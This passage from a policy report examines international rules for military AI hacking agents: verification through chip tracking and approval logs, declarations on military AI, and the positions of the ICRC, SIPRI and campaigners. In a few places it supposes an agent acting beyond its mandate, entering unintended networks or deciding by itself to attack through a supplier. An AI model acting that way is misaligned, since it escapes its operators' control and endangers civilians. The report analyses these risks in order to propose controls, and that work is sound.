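A treaty could address this by shifting the burden of proof. Once investigators traced an operation to a state, that state would have to produce its log of approvals, and the other parties would treat a refusal as a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for treating a refusal to cooperate this way. But producing the log means admitting the operation. A state that wanted to keep it covert would deny it and dispute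 the evidence, so the rule would probably work better in open war, when denial matters less.

### Chips and models

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements starts with hardware, because developers need large numbers of chips and outsiders can sometimes find them. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods:

- States can use five of them without permission: satellite images and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
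- Three require access to a data centre, a chip factory or an AI developer.
- Two require special chips that report where they are or how people use them.

Wasil and colleagues examined ten verification methods, all for detecting unauthorised training or unauthorised data centres. They left the unauthorised use of a finished model to later research, although for hacking agents that is the most important thing to verify.

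Baker and colleagues do cover use, and describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could provide separate evidence of a breach. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, power consumption. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. These last three could start with little preparation, but states could probably get around the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of research problems. The scheme is meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. For smaller uses of a leading model, Baker and colleagues think only the chip features and the interception devices might work.

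A state could also hide its chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a facility must be before outsiders can no longer find it. They measure size in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power needed | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A cooling plant far too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
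| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most facilities of 10,000 chips if the owner doesn't try to hide them, but that the chances of finding one fall sharply below that size. About 20 million advanced AI chips exist, and researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after more tracing. A hacking unit that runs a downloaded model needs very few chips. One of the proposals they compare would monitor groups as small as 16 H100s, but outsiders could not find so few.

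Inspectors can learn more on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as possible now, though too labour-intensive to be continuous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. For export controls, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours of a data centre in which an auditor directs the camera. These methods can confirm that the chips are where their owner says they are, but not whether they are running a hacking agent. Finding a general-purpose model on them would not prove a violation, since states would not ban such models.

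Monitoring would be more useful for agents that run in large, declared data centres. Harack and colleagues think that five years of serious effort could make rules about data-centre computations verifiable, including a rule that only certain users may send sensitive cyber security requests. A cloud company might then be able to show that a military customer's agent had stopped for approval where the rules required it, without revealing the target. But the military could avoid this monitoring by running a downloaded model on its own hardware.

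### Whether to leave cyber out for this reason

One argument for keeping cyber operations out of the Geneva talks is that states will not accept limits they cannot check, and nobody can check limits on hacking agents. Borghard and Lonergan support much of this reasoning, since they think cyber arms control agreements are unlikely while governments cannot detect cheating. Daley gives a reason why better technology might not solve the problem. A state that fears leaks restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of leaks.

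But much of the argument also applies to drones. Whether a drone waits for approval before it fires may depend only on a software setting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. They carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. A software setting emits nothing that inspectors could measure, and the owner can change it as soon as they leave.

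Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" extent today and a "limited" extent after five years of serious effort. But they expect rules on data-centre computations to become verifiable in that time. If they are right, a hacking agent in a monitored data centre could eventually be easier to check than a drone.

Drones are easier to verify in other respects. Observers can photograph and count them, and investigators can recover the wreckage. Inspectors might also examine a drone's design to confirm that its AI has no access to the firing mechanism, though Harack and colleagues doubt that states would allow this, because it would expose unrelated secrets. In a hacking agent, the barrier between a decision and its effect is usually just more code. The difficulty of verification is therefore a good reason not to ban possession of hacking agents.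 But states have spent years negotiating a rule on human approval for drones despite nearly the same verification problem, so it is a poor reason to leave out such a rule for hacking agents.

States also accept some arms treaties without verification. None of the CCW's protocols has an inspectorate, and neither does the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans a whole class of weapons. Negotiations on a verification system for that convention failed because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. Daley explains that biological technology is also hard to inspect because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Hacking software has the same dual-use problem.

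The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, is not a very encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. An unverified treaty can set a standard and give officials a reason to refuse an order, but it does little to reassure a rival. States would probably be more tempted to cheat on limits on hacking, which many of them use all the time, than on a ban on biological weapons, which few armies have found useful.

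Pessimism about verification has been wrong before. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* describes the 1946 American plan to put uranium under international control from the mine onwards, because nothing less seemed able to prevent cheating. The Soviet Union refused, and some people concluded that nuclear arms control would never succeed. Later treaties did, partly because governments limited things they could count, such as missiles. The same approach to hacking agents would favour limits on damage that victims can see and on the few commands that cause it, and would not restrict possession.

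### Building confidence without inspections

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Confidence Building Measures*, recommend that rival states that cannot agree on arms control try to make misunderstandings less likely. They discuss measures developed through the UN's expert groups and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a regional security body whose members include Russia and the United States.

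A government could begin by publishing a doctrine that states which steps its software agents may take alone, which ones a person must approve, and whether these rules apply in peacetime. It could do this without revealing its targets or the software flaws it exploits. Such a doctrine would be most informative from the United States, whose public directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities. Other states could not check that the military followed the doctrine, but a victim with evidence of a violation could cite it, as could an officer who objected to an order.

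In 2024 the UN opened a worldwide directory of points of contact, officials whom other governments can reach in a cyber emergency. These contacts could be especially useful if an agent got into a network its operators never meant it to enter, because the operators could tell the victim how to stop it. They would have to admit that the agent was theirs, so they would probably call only if staying silent was worse, for instance if the agent had reached a nuclear warning system. The victim might also suspect a trick and refuse to follow the instructions.

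Mistrust of this kind has spoiled similar offers before. Harack and colleagues recount that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology of permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. When it later considered sharing control technology with Pakistan, the Pakistanis worried that the Americans could use it to disable Pakistan's weapons. Governments that want to help one another control hacking agents would therefore do better to publish designs for approval logs and stop commands than to hand over finished software.

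States could also exchange information about legal reviews. Blanchard and Goussac note that Christof Heyns asked for transparency in reviews of robotic weapons as early as 2013. Nayak and colleagues propose that each state give the ICRC the findings of its review within 90 days of an autonomous cyber weapon becoming ready for use. The review panel would include an independent expert on AI governance and a specialist in IHL. Few armed forces are likely to hand over complete findings, since these could reveal what the weapon does. But they might share the questions their lawyers ask and the number of trials an agent must pass, which would help states that have never reviewed such a system.

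Joint experiments could start before any treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. AI changes too fast for another twenty-year project, but researchers from rival countries could test an approval log on a simulated network within months. One team would try to secretly run an agent without approval, and another would look for the missing log entries. The results would give governments an estimate of how often cheating would go undetected.

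## Declarations and resolutions on military AI as a place for cyber rules

Many governments have already backed declarations and resolutions on military AI as a whole, and the promises in them seem to cover hacking agents. None of these documents is legally binding, and governments backed them without agreeing on inspections or on whether software is a weapon.

The United States launched a Political Declaration in February 2023 and invited other states to endorse it. That month, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Later summits in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026 each produced a further text. According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the UN General Assembly took up military AI in 2024 and adopted its first resolution on it, 79/239, that December.

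### What the texts cover

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* applies to the "development, deployment, or use of military AI capabilities". It does not name cyber operations, but its description of AI includes applications that "perform tasks that remain purely in the digital realm". Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the text. His commentary with an army lawyer, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), explains that "military AI capabilities" include far more than weapons, even software for payroll and promotions. A definition that broad surely also covers an agent that a military cyber unit sends into an enemy network.

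The Hague summit's Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) concerns "the responsible use of AI in the military domain" and does not mention cyber operations either. But the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) does. It covers "AI capabilities in the military domain, including systems enabled by AI", and its list of applications that could deserve "particular policy attention" includes "AI in cyber operations" as a separate item from AI-enabled weapons. A government can therefore accept that the Blueprint covers hacking agents without accepting that code is a weapon.

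The Blueprint contains no commitments specific to cyber operations, however, and the next summit, in A Coruña, added none. Its Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) cover the "life cycles of AI in the military domain" but mention cyber only as a threat to AI systems. The Pathways build on the two earlier texts, so leaving out cyber operations does not withdraw what states accepted in Seoul.

UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), covers the "whole life cycle of artificial intelligence capabilities applied in the military domain", from pre-design to decommissioning. It does not name cyber operations, and it excludes AI "in the civilian domain". The resolution would probably not cover a company's work on a general-purpose model, but it would cover a cyber unit's work to turn that model into an attack agent.

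States have not agreed where the military domain ends. UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the agenda for UN talks in June 2026, still included the question "What is the 'military domain'?" for delegates to discuss. The answer matters for hacking because civilian intelligence services do a good deal of it. A government that wanted to avoid commitments on military AI could give its AI agents to such a service instead of the army.

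### Separation from the weapons and cyber talks

The founders of REAIM wanted a broader discussion than the one about lethal autonomous weapons, according to RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). The General Assembly separated the subjects more formally in resolution 79/239, when it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". It also wanted the two discussions to complement each other, and a 2025 General Assembly draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons repeated that aim. The Political Declaration and the Seoul Blueprint are both "without prejudice" to related talks elsewhere.

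None of this wording excludes the substation agent. The instruction to focus on other areas applies only to the Secretary-General's report, and it is arguably a reason to discuss the agent there. If delegates in Geneva do not treat the agent as a lethal autonomous weapon, it falls under "areas other than" such weapons.

The resolution does not mention the UN cyber talks or exclude matters that belong to them. Both the resolution and the Seoul Blueprint mention the GGE on LAWS and two other disarmament bodies, but not the Open-ended Working Group on cyber security, which was meeting at the time. In the report that followed, the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), states did refer to the working group, indicating that future discussions should complement existing processes such as this one.

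This is a reasonable way to avoid duplication, but it makes it easy for each forum to leave the subject to the other, and no one has decided which should deal with an army's hacking agent.

In the Secretary-General's report, some governments cited intrusion detection as an opportunity for AI. Several mentioned AI-enabled cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, but the report lists these under "potential areas of misuse". That category hardly covers a commander who wants to use an AI agent to attack a lawful target and needs to know how to supervise it. Weeks later, however, the Secretary-General's *Current developments in science and technology* (2025) included "defensive and offensive" information technology among the AI systems that some states had already tested or fielded.

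The General Assembly's second resolution on military AI, 80/58 of December 2025, led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Cyber security shared a 90-minute session with biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons. The guiding question on cyber security was how "civilian AI models" might improve defence or reveal new vulnerabilities, which again left out what armed forces do with such models. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that most of the discussion was about conventional operations, such as the use of the Maven system to help American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year.

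A separate UN track on AI governance, by contrast, leaves out military uses. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft resolution with this exclusion, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). A general-purpose model may therefore fall under one set of talks when a company sells it to programmers and another when an army uses it. The Secretary-General had urged states to look carefully at this blurring of civilian and military AI.

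### The advantages of a wide scope

The best argument for putting cyber rules in these texts is that states could avoid several disputes that show no sign of ending. A government that wants to bring the substation agent under the Geneva characterisation must first argue that software can be a weapon. The Political Declaration covers the agent as long as it uses AI and a military organisation develops, deploys or uses it.

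The texts also apply before a war, while an agent is waiting in the maintenance company's network. The Political Declaration calls for safeguards against failures in any military AI capability. Steene and Jenks add that this includes capabilities with no role in an attack, and that unintended consequences may come from lawful conduct. If the waiting agent accidentally crashed the company's computers, the safeguards should let its operators notice and respond.

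Critics can object that a text broad enough to cover payroll cannot set precise rules for hacking. Steene and Jenks partly answer this by saying that tests and safeguards should become stricter as the possible consequences grow more serious. An agent that can cut off electricity would then need much more testing than one that schedules repairs. But each military would judge the seriousness for itself, and it might not know that a clinic depends on the same electricity supply.

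Some governments, including Argentina, told the Secretary-General that rules on military AI should clearly distinguish lethal from non-lethal uses, although Argentina also wanted common standards, particularly in cyber defence and cyber security. If states adopted that distinction, they would probably class most cyber operations as non-lethal and regulate them more lightly. They could then easily overlook the indirect harm that makes these operations dangerous.

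### What the commitments would require at the substation

Suppose the commander's government has endorsed the Political Declaration and all three REAIM texts, and wants to keep its word.

Senior officials would have to oversee the agent's development and deployment, because shutting down a power supply is a high-consequence application. Steene and Jenks point out that this commitment does not cover use, so no senior official would need to approve this attack. They cite the reviews under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as an example of such oversight. But that directive exempts autonomous cyber capabilities, so the United States would need a different procedure for the agent.

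The most demanding commitment for a hacking agent may be that it must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be rigorously tested within them. The A Coruña text also calls for linking systems to the use cases for which the military has tested and validated them. A unit that had tested its agent only on copies of power companies' networks could not then send it through a maintenance company's network without further tests. However, the unit defines the uses itself and could choose one as broad as "disrupting enemy infrastructure", which would be explicit but hardly well defined.

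The government would also have to take steps to ensure lawful use, such as legal reviews, which the Declaration does not limit to weapons. The A Coruña text asks for reviews of "weapons, means, and methods of warfare", which partly reopens the argument about how to classify software. The officers who use or approve the agent would need enough training to understand its limits and avoid trusting it too readily.

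During the operation, the unit should be able to detect and respond to unintended consequences, for instance by deactivating the agent. If the agent began attacking the maintenance company's other customers, its operators should find out and stop it. An agent that could neither report back nor recognise such a mistake itself would probably fail this test. Malware like NotPetya certainly would, since its makers could not recall it once it had spread.

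No commitment clearly requires a person to approve the command that opens the breakers. The Seoul text calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, but governments could argue that opening a breaker is not force. The A Coruña text discusses human involvement mainly for software that advises commanders, and lets the degree of involvement depend on the context. The commander could therefore let the agent choose both the substation and when to cut the power. The texts also do not require a fixed deadline, a network boundary or a cap on the number of machines, which are among the most useful controls on such an agent.

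Under the Seoul text, the commander could not blame the software afterwards, because responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". The A Coruña text adds that states and individuals are accountable for omissions as well as actions, and calls for audit trails, clear chains of command and reviews after operations. The audit trails and reviews could help investigators learn why the clinic lost power. But Steene and Jenks read the Declaration's audit commitment as covering only a state's own defence personnel. Also, none of the texts would oblige the unit to tell the maintenance company about any hidden account the agent had left in the company's network.

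### Voluntary promises and absent powers

A government that ignored these commitments would break a political promise but no law. Steene and Jenks stress that the Declaration adds no legal obligations. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but they decide what is appropriate. RSIS argues that the Seoul Blueprint will achieve little unless countries commit resources to it. Testing an agent on many realistic networks is expensive, and a unit with a tight schedule has an incentive to do less of it.

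The table compares the texts.

| Text | Names cyber operations? | Support | Notable absences or opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | 47 states by November 2023 | China, Russia |
| The Hague Call to Action (2023) | No | 57 states | Israel, Russia |
| Seoul Blueprint (2024) | Yes | 61 states | China, Russia |
| Resolution 79/239 (2024) | No | 159 votes in favour | 2 against, 5 abstentions |
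| A Coruña Pathways (2026) | Only as a threat to AI systems | 45 states | China, India, Israel, Russia, United States |

Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* gives the count for the Declaration. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) gives the figure for The Hague, where every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia joined. TechSpot reported that the organisers had not invited Russia. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted the supporters in Seoul, who included the United States but not China, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. In A Coruña, only 35 of about 80 states signed at the summit, according to Ermert's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists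 45.

Of the three summit texts, the A Coruña text is the most detailed on testing and records but has the fewest supporters. The detail alone may not explain the low support, because American policy also changed for other reasons. The United States led the effort in 2023 under President Biden. After Donald Trump returned to office, it voted with Russia against two resolutions on military AI in a General Assembly committee (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It also stayed away from the June 2026 talks.

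Another vote gives better evidence that states accept general promises more easily than firm rules. The second of those resolutions called for "human control and oversight" to continue over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations record, the Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9. France and the United Kingdom voted against it, though both support REAIM, whose Seoul text contains a similar but voluntary sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. They may have objected to other parts of the resolution. Still, a government's support for a broad declaration on military AI is a poor guide to how it would vote on a firm rule about autonomous hacking agents.

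The absences matter because China, Russia and the United States have some of the most capable hacking forces, and only the Assembly's resolutions formally address all three. In 2023 China recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. The Assembly might therefore be the better place to involve it. Resolution 80/58 passed by 167 votes to 5 but produced only a discussion. The Secretary-General had recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process", but governments disagreed about whether to create one, and at the June talks Russia firmly opposed any binding measures.

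GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says the informal talks might grow into a single forum for military AI, but warns that the many existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult. Such a forum would at least settle whether hacking agents belong with AI or with cyber security. It would probably have to work by consensus to attract Russia, and would then have the same weakness as the CCW and the Global Mechanism.

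Supporters of these texts can add cyber rules without waiting for such a forum. The Political Declaration allows its endorsers to refine or add measures, and a REAIM summit can adopt a text that only some of its participants accept. Willing states could add that a person must approve any command by which an AI agent shuts down an essential service, and that the agent must have a deadline and a defined network boundary. These rules would not restrain Russia or China, but they would give the cyber units of countries such as France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands a common standard, which those governments could test before proposing it to rivals.

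## What the ICRC, UNIDIR, SIPRI and campaign groups have said

In the statements discussed here, the organisations that have shaped the debate on autonomous weapons hardly ever call for rules on hacking agents, though none opposes such rules. UNIDIR asked directly whether that debate should include cyber operations in 2017, before AI agents could hack. The ICRC has since raised autonomous hacking in the cyber talks. SIPRI has studied whether to connect autonomous weapons with military AI in general, and campaigners have concentrated on weapons that use physical force.

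### UNIDIR's reasons for studying both together

In 2017 UNIDIR pointed out that conventional weapons would become more autonomous through computer code, so delegates who looked mainly at the physical object would miss much of the problem. It quoted the researcher Alessandro Guarino, who argued that a robot and a purely software agent differ mainly in the environment where they operate.

UNIDIR also found that the two technologies pose similar practical problems for governments. Private companies do most of the research on both. Anyone can copy the software cheaply, which makes export controls hard to enforce. Lawyers who review new weapons cannot easily test a system that keeps learning after deployment. Armed forces also want autonomy for much the same reasons in both fields, such as faster responses and better ways to find an enemy's weaknesses.

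UNIDIR said Stuxnet had shown that code can have physical effects, and that such effects could kill people directly. It was replying to people who thought cyberattacks fell outside the CCW talks because they are not lethal. It also observed that the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon at the time would not automatically exclude autonomous cyber operations, but it left the CCW's parties to decide whether to include them.

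UNIDIR advises against merging the two sets of talks. States can follow that advice and still use the same definition in both forums, and experts can study a shared problem without negotiating a joint text.

For the 2026 talks, UNIDIR produced scenarios for Geneva, which covered only physical weapons, and a separate comparison of governments' legal views for the cyber talks. The comparison matters in Geneva too, because the meaning of "engage" in the September definition may depend on which of those views prevails.

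### What the ICRC has asked for in each forum

The ICRC has recommended binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, applies force when information from its sensors matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The sensors may measure heat, movement, weight or electromagnetic signals, among other things.

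A weapon does not need AI to meet this definition, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The substation agent is a harder case because it reads text from other computers and has no sensors in the ordinary sense, although network traffic consists of physical signals. It is also doubtful that opening a circuit breaker counts as applying force. The older definition that UNIDIR cited suited software better because it counted neutralising a target as an attack. Nothing in the 2025 paper suggests that the ICRC chose the newer wording to exclude software.

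The paper explicitly leaves aside several subjects, including accountability, ethics, police use and proliferation, and excludes software that only helps people make decisions. Cyber operations do not appear in the definition or among these exclusions, so the paper doesn't settle whether the ICRC would count a hacking agent as an autonomous weapon.

Some of the ICRC's proposals would be very hard to apply to such an agent. It wants commanders to assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, wherever and whenever it is active. It also wants to limit these weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. An agent that travels through a maintenance company's network can't meet that condition, although a navy sometimes can at sea. The ICRC would have to rewrite parts of its proposals to cover hacking agents. That would be a reasonable argument for separate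 rules, though the ICRC has not made it.

In a July 2026 working paper for the Global Mechanism, where states discuss cyber issues, the ICRC described six threats to civilians, the last of which was the use of AI in cyber operations. It said that some AI tools could now perform complex tasks at every stage, from reconnaissance to causing effects, and that both state operators and civilian hackers were using AI. It was concerned about indiscriminate attacks, damage to civilian infrastructure and uncontrolled escalation, and asked states to consider whether "increasingly autonomous" capabilities needed additional limits. The paper did not mention autonomous weapons or the CCW.

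A month later the ICRC sent the GGE on LAWS a paper whose proposed additions did not mention cyber operations. It urged states not to weaken or narrow the definition in paragraph 25, and it wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, for example against wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces would use them. These are reasons to prioritize weapons that target people, but they don't imply that software which disables a hospital is less dangerous.

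The two papers appeared a month apart, so the ICRC more likely tailored each one to its forum than forgot either subject. It also treats the two subjects separately in its general account of military AI.

None of these papers recommends treating autonomous hacking and autonomous weapons as one subject. The ICRC says existing law applies to autonomous hacking, but it has also asked governments to consider whether hacking agents need new law, as it has already concluded autonomous weapons do.

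### How SIPRI set the scope of its studies

SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) defines autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. An autonomous system can be "hardware or software", so the definition includes the substation agent. The survey was narrower, covering 381 systems, all of them weapons or unarmed military robots.

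SIPRI preferred to examine autonomy one function at a time instead of calling a whole system autonomous. A weapon that steers itself may raise few concerns, while one that chooses its own targets raises many. The method would also work well for a hacking agent, since it separates scanning a network from choosing which machine to disable. SIPRI's account of the method was meant to help CCW delegates discuss weapons and did not apply it to hacking.

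The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) summarises the SIPRI study's eight recommendations. One was to look beyond targeting to swarms and intelligence processing, and another was to ensure that controls did not hold back civilian innovation. SIPRI therefore wanted a broader discussion than the one in Geneva, but it did not recommend adding cyber operations.

Blanchard and Goussac's 2025 report for SIPRI covers the negotiations instead of the technology. They define autonomous weapons as weapons that can select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. They mention cyber operations only to suggest that experts could write a legal manual on autonomous weapons like the Tallinn Manuals on cyber operations. The report does not recommend either including or excluding hacking agents.

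The report recommends that states take account of the risks that autonomous weapons share with other uses of AI in decisions to use force. Blanchard and Goussac think governments are so concerned with avoiding duplication between forums that they miss chances to coordinate. They give the example of AI that recommends targets to commanders. A hacking agent that picks its own target raises the same question about the human role, if disabling a computer counts as using force.

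### What the campaigners have said

Campaigners usually define autonomous weapons by their use of sensors and force. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) covers systems that detect a target and apply force to it after processing sensor data. The group's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) adds that sensor processing, not a person, determines the specific object attacked and the exact time and place.

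This definition covers force against objects as well as people, so it includes a drone that destroys an unattended transformer. The substation agent also determines what to attack and when. Its status under the definition is doubtful only because the definition refers to sensors and force.

Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. Its examples include systems whose location or duration nobody can limit, and systems that could change their mission parameters without human approval. Malware like NotPetya would have the first problem, and a hacking agent that decided by itself to attack through a supplier might have the second.

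The campaign would also ban all autonomous weapons that target people, even those under human control, because it says a system that processes people through sensors dehumanises them by reducing them to objects. This is the campaigners' clearest reason for concentrating on weapons aimed at people. It explains why they treat a drone that hunts soldiers as especially objectionable, but it is not an argument against also regulating software that cuts off a clinic's power.

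Stop Killer Robots has since made what its account of its activities calls a "strategic decision to widen the scope of its work" from autonomous weapons to include AI. It objects to the lack of rules on AI "in the application of force" and to the destruction of infrastructure that provides essential services. This shows that the campaign was willing to take on a second subject before it had won a treaty on the first, though it does not amount to a position on hacking.

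Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign, uses a similar definition based on sensors and force. Bonnie Docherty, who works for Human Rights Watch and teaches at Harvard, proposed a treaty in *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty* in 2020. The treaty would maintain meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that operate without it. Whether it would cover the substation agent depends on whether shutting off power counts as force.

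Cyber operations came up at a campaign event during the CCW meeting of April 2018. Digital Watch's *Defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2018) reports that Allison Pytlak of Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, said cyber terms were hard to standardise. "Cyber-attack" alone had more than 15 definitions. She was warning about definitions, and Digital Watch's account does not present her remarks as an argument for or against a wider treaty. Reaching Critical Will later published regular reports on the UN cyber talks as well as the weapons talks, making it one of the few groups to follow both.

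Article 36's position is harder to establish. Its director, Richard Moyes, took part in UNIDIR's 2015 meeting on cyber operations and autonomous technology, so the organisation encountered the question early. Article 36's 2013 test of meaningful human control could apply to software, but that does not mean the organisation has called for this.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published open letters on autonomous weapons in 2015 and 2017. The first called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control and gave armed quadcopters as an example. The second warned that hackers could make such weapons misbehave. Both letters were about physical weapons, and neither is evidence that the Institute would oppose rules for hacking agents.

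### The dispute over widening the talks

None of these organisations makes a tactical case for leaving cyber operations out in the statements above. The closest parallel is the disagreement Blanchard and Goussac found over whether to move autonomous weapons into broader talks on military AI. Supporters think delegates could then deal with problems specific to AI, and that states would be less likely to adopt contradictory rules. Those who want a treaty fear the move would amount to admitting that the Geneva effort is failing. They think a separate forum with a single subject offers the only hope of binding rules.

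A narrow rule could also encourage armies to switch tools. If a treaty stopped the commander from sending the drone to the substation, the commander could send the agent instead. The clinic would still lose power, and no human would have approved the target in either case. A rule that also covered cyber operations would remove this incentive, and its drafters could define the required human decisions without referring to sensors or explosives.

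The most practical objection is the lack of time. Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. The total would be 30 days, the same as the GGE had between 2024 and 2026 to agree on elements with no legal force. Seven countries had wanted to move faster, with 25 days and a draft protocol in 2027. If delegates first had to decide whether code is a weapon and whether a power cut is an attack, they could easily use up much of the 30 days.

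Consensus makes the risk greater because every new subject gives a government another reason to object, and a state that wanted no treaty might welcome a long argument about software. Treaty supporters also have a good deal to lose. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026. The states counted in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* may disagree about hacking agents even though they agree about drones.

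However, a narrow scope did not persuade the United States and Russia in November. So leaving cyber out is not enough to secure a treaty mandate, but that does not suggest that adding it would help.

People also disagree about what a narrow agreement would lead to. Some of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees saw even a modest text as a useful step towards stronger rules. Others feared that governments with little ambition would adopt a weak text and then claim to have done their duty. The ICRC's history of landmines gives some support to the first view, since states began with restrictions and later agreed on a complete ban, but they agreed on that ban outside the CCW. Within the CCW, a single party could block any later extension to software, so those who would postpone the subject cannot count on being able to add it there later.

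People also disagree about when to act. Some interviewees thought that rules adopted too soon might miss the most common uses of autonomous weapons. Some also thought that progress might require a disaster, as when Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 helped bring about the 2008 treaty. The ICRC, however, thinks some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely used the weapon, and cites exploding bullets, which states renounced in 1868, and blinding lasers. AI agents have already broken into real organisations, so it is no longer too early to discuss them. But no one has yet documented a military agent causing a blackout, and a rule written now would have to anticipate some of the ways armies will use such agents.

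Delegates could reduce the tactical risk by adding a sentence that leaves the status of autonomous cyber capabilities open. This would take much less time than a full set of cyber rules, and it would stop governments from treating the omission as permission. But the sentence would need consensus, and the United States might respond by asking for an explicit exclusion like the one in its own directive. Treaty supporters may reasonably prefer ambiguity to an explicit exclusion.

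Supporters of rules for hacking agents can also press for them in New York without changing the Geneva text, as the ICRC did in July. This avoids delaying the weapons talks, but it depends on the Global Mechanism, which also works by consensus. The campaigners' experience would be useful there, since they have spent more than a decade explaining to diplomats what human control means.

The table lists the main statements and what each implies for cyber operations.

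| Body | Document | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR | Paper on autonomous weapons and cyber operations | 2017 | Parties should consider whether cyber fits the definition; the talks should stay separate |
| ICRC | Position paper on autonomous weapons | October 2025 | Defines them by sensors and force; neither includes nor excludes cyber |
| ICRC | Working paper for the cyber talks | July 2026 | Asks whether autonomous cyber capabilities need additional limits |
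| ICRC | Working paper for the weapons talks | August 2026 | Wants the definition kept; proposes no addition on cyber |
| SIPRI | Study of autonomy in weapon systems | November 2017 | Counts software as potentially autonomous; surveys weapons and military robots |
| SIPRI | Report on multilateral policy | September 2025 | Favours coordination with military AI talks; no recommendation on cyber |
| Stop Killer Robots | Policy brief | April 2025 | Defines autonomous weapons by sensors and force; takes no position on cyber in the definition |
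| Human Rights Watch and Harvard | Docherty's treaty proposal | 2020 | Wants human control over the use of force; the status of cyber depends on what counts as force |
| Reaching Critical Will | Remarks at a campaign event | April 2018 | Warns that cyber terms lack standard definitions |
| Article 36 | Papers on human control | 2013 | Wants human control over each attack; view on including cyber not established |
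| Future of Life Institute | Open letters | 2015 and 2017 | Concerned with physical weapons, including the risk of hacking; view on including cyber not established |
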